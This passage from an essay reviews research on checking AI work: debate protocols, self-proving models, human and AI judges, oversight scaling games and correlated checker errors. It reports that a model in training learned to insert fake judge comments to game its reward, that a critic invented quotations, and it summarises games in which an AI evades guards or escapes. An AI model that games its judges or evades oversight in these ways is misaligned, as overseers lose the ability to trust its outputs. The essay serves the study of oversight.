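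The AI must be able to write its reasoning as steps that people could check, given enough time. An AI that recognises a good treatment plan from patterns in millions of cases may not be able to do this.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Writing out a complete argument can take a lot of work. Alice could save time by summarising her argument and expanding only the part that Bob disputes, but a dishonest Alice could use this shortcut to cheat.

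Suppose Alice claims that a 2,000-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two enormous primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number has factors, but not what they are. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. Both know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither can say which without finding a factor, which is practically impossible. If Bob picks a range at random, Alice's claim about it will probably be true and he will lose.

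This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that it came up in experiments before theorists had an answer. A treatment plan could have the same problem if it rested on hundreds of plausible claims and everyone suspected that one was wrong.

In *prover-estimator debate*, Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she picked until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. Alice gains points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she is wrong, in proportion to the size of the error.

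Suppose Alice uses four ranges, and the number's smaller factor is in one of them. For each range, Bob gives a 75% probability to the claim that the factor is not there, and he adds that exactly one of the four claims is false. If Alice picks a range at random and says that 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 points three times out of four and loses 0.75 points one time out of four. Her average gain is zero, so she no longer benefits from hiding the flaw from both Bob and herself.

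Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can match any dishonest Alice using about as much computing power as she does. An honest Alice can also win if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most of them do still holds even if a few are flawed. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right is much less stable, because a 1% doubt about each step could add up to complete doubt about the conclusion.

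If every argument Alice can find for a true claim is too unstable, the protocol rejects the claim. It gives up some completeness to preserve soundness, which is the safer choice for a hospital, though the hospital could miss some good advice. Bob's work may also grow about eightfold with each extra claim in a split, so Alice can't make many claims at once. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of its authors found and fixed the error.

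These theorems cover only part of what a company would need before relying on debate. Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, considers an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The company would have to show that the AI is good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest once in use, and that its work can tolerate some errors. The theorems help only with the link between winning and honesty. Chen and colleagues warn that even this help assumes that the two debaters are equally able and that one of them tells the truth.

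### Training a model to be checkable

A developer can also train a model to produce evidence with its answers. Chen and colleagues describe the *self-proving models* of Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum, which prove each answer to a verifier through an interactive proof.

Suppose a model outputs 53 as the largest number that divides both 212 and 159. The verifier can confirm that 53 divides both. To show that no larger number does, the model also outputs the equation 212 − 159 = 53. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, so it can't be larger than 53.

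An accuracy score measures how often a model is right, but a user can't tell from it whether a particular answer is right. A self-proving model also has to prove its answer to a verifier. A sound verifier rejects wrong answers to every question, whichever model wrote them, while the model only has to succeed on most of the questions it is likely to receive. This works only for questions that already have an interactive proof.

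Kirchner and colleagues (2024) tried a less strict method for school mathematics, aiming for solutions that people could follow. They trained a small verifier model to recognise correct solutions, a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" prover to write wrong solutions that would fool it. People working under time pressure also became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions. However, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that this training aims more at clear reasoning than at true conclusions.

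### Debates with human judges

Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer, whether or not that answer is right. In early experiments, debate helped when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not, partly because they could quote the passage that settled the question. The benefit was smaller or disappeared when the judge could see everything the debaters could.

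*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested how accurately people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after one-sided advice.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half started with a false belief about the general topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one, and then chose again.

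The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, from somewhat below chance (50%) to somewhat above it, while consultancy made no significant difference. Accuracy reached 65.3% when several people voted with different weights. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this rise was not statistically significant.

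Debaters can also win through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote debates about detective stories with known culprits. In some, they gave one side longer arguments, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing that favoured it. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

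The study was too small to establish an effect for any one trick. It also included only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary jargon may do less harm. But a model trained for millions of rounds to win debates could find better tricks.

### Debates with AI judges

People can't judge millions of training debates, so developers would probably use AI to judge most of them. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

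Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. They had strong models solve programming problems and visual puzzles, while weaker models judged whether the solutions were right. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections itself. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, the judge mostly summarised the objections instead of checking them. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the first criticism. This explanation rests on only five pairings, so it needs more testing.

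Very weak judges may do better when the two sides cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their differences step by step instead of trying to win. This beat debate by 6.3% for the weakest judge but did worse than debate for two stronger judges, perhaps because those judges could learn from the conflict.

The most encouraging result comes from using debate during training. A model that learns from an AI judge's scores often turns to *reward hacking* (exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well). Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as judge. The judge didn't have the correct answers, but the researchers did, so they could see when the model fooled it.

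Without a critic, the model soon learned to insert comments made to look as if they came from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Its scores kept rising while its accuracy fell.

The judge remained reliable for much longer with a critic. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, only slightly above the 72.6% reached without a critic, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. But accuracy with the critic also stayed near its peak, which matters because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

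The critic had to keep its objections short. Without a word limit, it learned to win almost every debate by writing at great length. Kenton and colleagues think fooling the judge is probably the normal result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. When they made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations and errors. They haven't shown that the method works where nobody can check the answers, which is where developers would most need it.

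### How large a gap can oversight cross?

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in ability between overseer and system grows. They had pairs of models play four games in which a "Guard" tried to catch or contain a "Houdini". They rated the models on the Elo scale from chess, on which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven.

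They then estimated the success of oversight in stages. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still, and every stage must succeed. If each of three stages works 90% of the time, the whole chain works only 73% of the time. For a total gap of 400 points and the best number of stages, they estimated these success rates:

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
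|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate's much higher estimate is not directly comparable with the others, because a judge who chose at random would be right half the time, whereas a random player would almost never win the other games. The estimates fall further as the gap between the checker and the system grows.

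The figures are extrapolations from games in which models that are now old were prompted to play the villain. They don't measure the chance of losing control of a real AI. But more capable models became better judges without becoming noticeably more persuasive debaters, which favours debate.

### When AI checkers share mistakes

Many developers now use one language model to check another's work without a debate between models. This is much less reliable than a proof assistant. In *LemmaBench* (2026), mathematicians reviewed 44 research-level proofs that an AI judge had accepted. They found that only 67% to 83% of the proofs were correct, depending on which model wrote them.

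Adding more AI checkers helps only to the extent that their mistakes are independent. If a checker misses 10% of a model's errors and can never detect half of those, 5% of the errors will get through however often it checks. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses this kind of limit. It recommends testing checkers on errors the model actually makes, because a checker that is excellent at catching random errors can still be poor at catching the model's own.

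Several studies have found such overlaps:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer.
- *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.
- *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models answering questions about medical images were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even when they couldn't see who wrote it.
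- In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small models was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

A hospital should therefore avoid having a model check its own advice. Using models from different developers may help more than these results suggest. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as checkers and found that their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Some models were strict and others lenient. But a low overlap doesn't mean the errors are independent, because the overlap also depends on how often each model is wrong.

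Errors that two checkers share are hard to detect because the checkers agree. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tests checkers on pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "the dose is above 5 milligrams" and "the dose is 5 milligrams or less". If two checkers each accept both claims, researchers know that they share an error, even without knowing the dose. The test can't detect a shared error when both checkers accept the false claim and reject the true one.

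### When results come late or never

AI performs better on work that can be checked quickly, such as code that a programmer can test in seconds, than on work with no such check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Training probably explains part of this gap. Developers can reward a model automatically when its program passes a test, but Elasky and colleagues note that for work such as designing experiments, developers rely heavily on human experts or ratings from other models.

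A checker can eventually compare a forecast with a clear outcome, but one outcome is weak evidence of how good the forecaster is. If an AI gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been reasonable. The checker needs about 140 events given that chance to tell reliably whether they happen 70% of the time rather than 60%. Collecting that many outcomes is feasible for forecasts of next week's hospital admissions but not for predictions about the 2040s.

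After a strategic decision, nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. If two hospitals merge on an AI's advice and waiting times fall, they might have fallen without the merger. The hospitals can check the AI's arithmetic and the documents it cites, but not, in the same way, whether it gave each consideration the right weight. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly distinguish facts, which people can compare with a source, from the habits of reasoning that a model picked up in training.

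A poor choice of research question may look sensible for years. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is about AI systems that do research on AI safety. Human reviewers correct the errors they notice, so the errors that remain, or that a model learns to make from their feedback, tend to be ones people miss. Reviewers may also have to hurry because AI produces so much. AI-generated safety research could therefore contain more errors than human research, even after human review.

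### Is a correct answer enough?

People disagree about whether even a conclusive check should satisfy them. In an October 2026 talk, the mathematician Terence Tao asked how comfortable people would be with an imagined AI-produced cancer treatment. It would have a formal certificate of correctness and would have passed a phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally precedes approval, but nobody would understand how the AI found it.

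Hullman (2026) reports in *Verification Is Not Knowledge* that critics thought Tao had missed the point, because a patient with advanced cancer would of course want the treatment. People who share this view see correct answers as the purpose of science and dismiss the demand for human understanding as gatekeeping or nostalgia.

Twenty-five Fields Medal winners, including Tao, took the opposite position for mathematics in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published that September. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but said that solutions are only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. In their view, AI companies harm mathematics by treating its famous problems as a benchmark.

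Hullman thinks defenders of understanding lose the argument when they treat it as a state of mind separate from the result. She cares about accountability, which requires someone who can explain the basis for a claim and answer challenges to it. The AI in Tao's example might have passed the trial by exploiting a weakness in it. If the treatment later failed, doctors would have nobody to ask why.

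Pesce (2026), in *Limits of Truth*, accepts that a proof checker works equally well however intelligent the prover is. But as the gap between people and the prover widens, people lose the ability to judge whether the statement was worth proving and means what they think it means. Mathematicians have faced a mild version of this problem since the 1977 proof that four colours are enough for any map. A computer checked nearly two thousand cases, and no person has ever surveyed the whole proof.

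For a theorem like that one, the critics have a good case, because anybody who understands the statement can use it safely without understanding the proof. But a certificate for a cancer treatment can cover only a formal model of the disease. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, then by the rule of three it could still affect up to one patient in 1,000.

Patients can benefit from a drug that nobody fully understands. Doctors began prescribing warfarin in the 1950s, but researchers didn't identify the enzyme it blocks until 1978. They knew early on, however, that it works against vitamin K. Doctors therefore knew how to treat an overdose, and why a patient who suddenly eats far more leafy vegetables may need a different dose. With only a certificate and a trial result, they might have learned these things from patients who came to harm.
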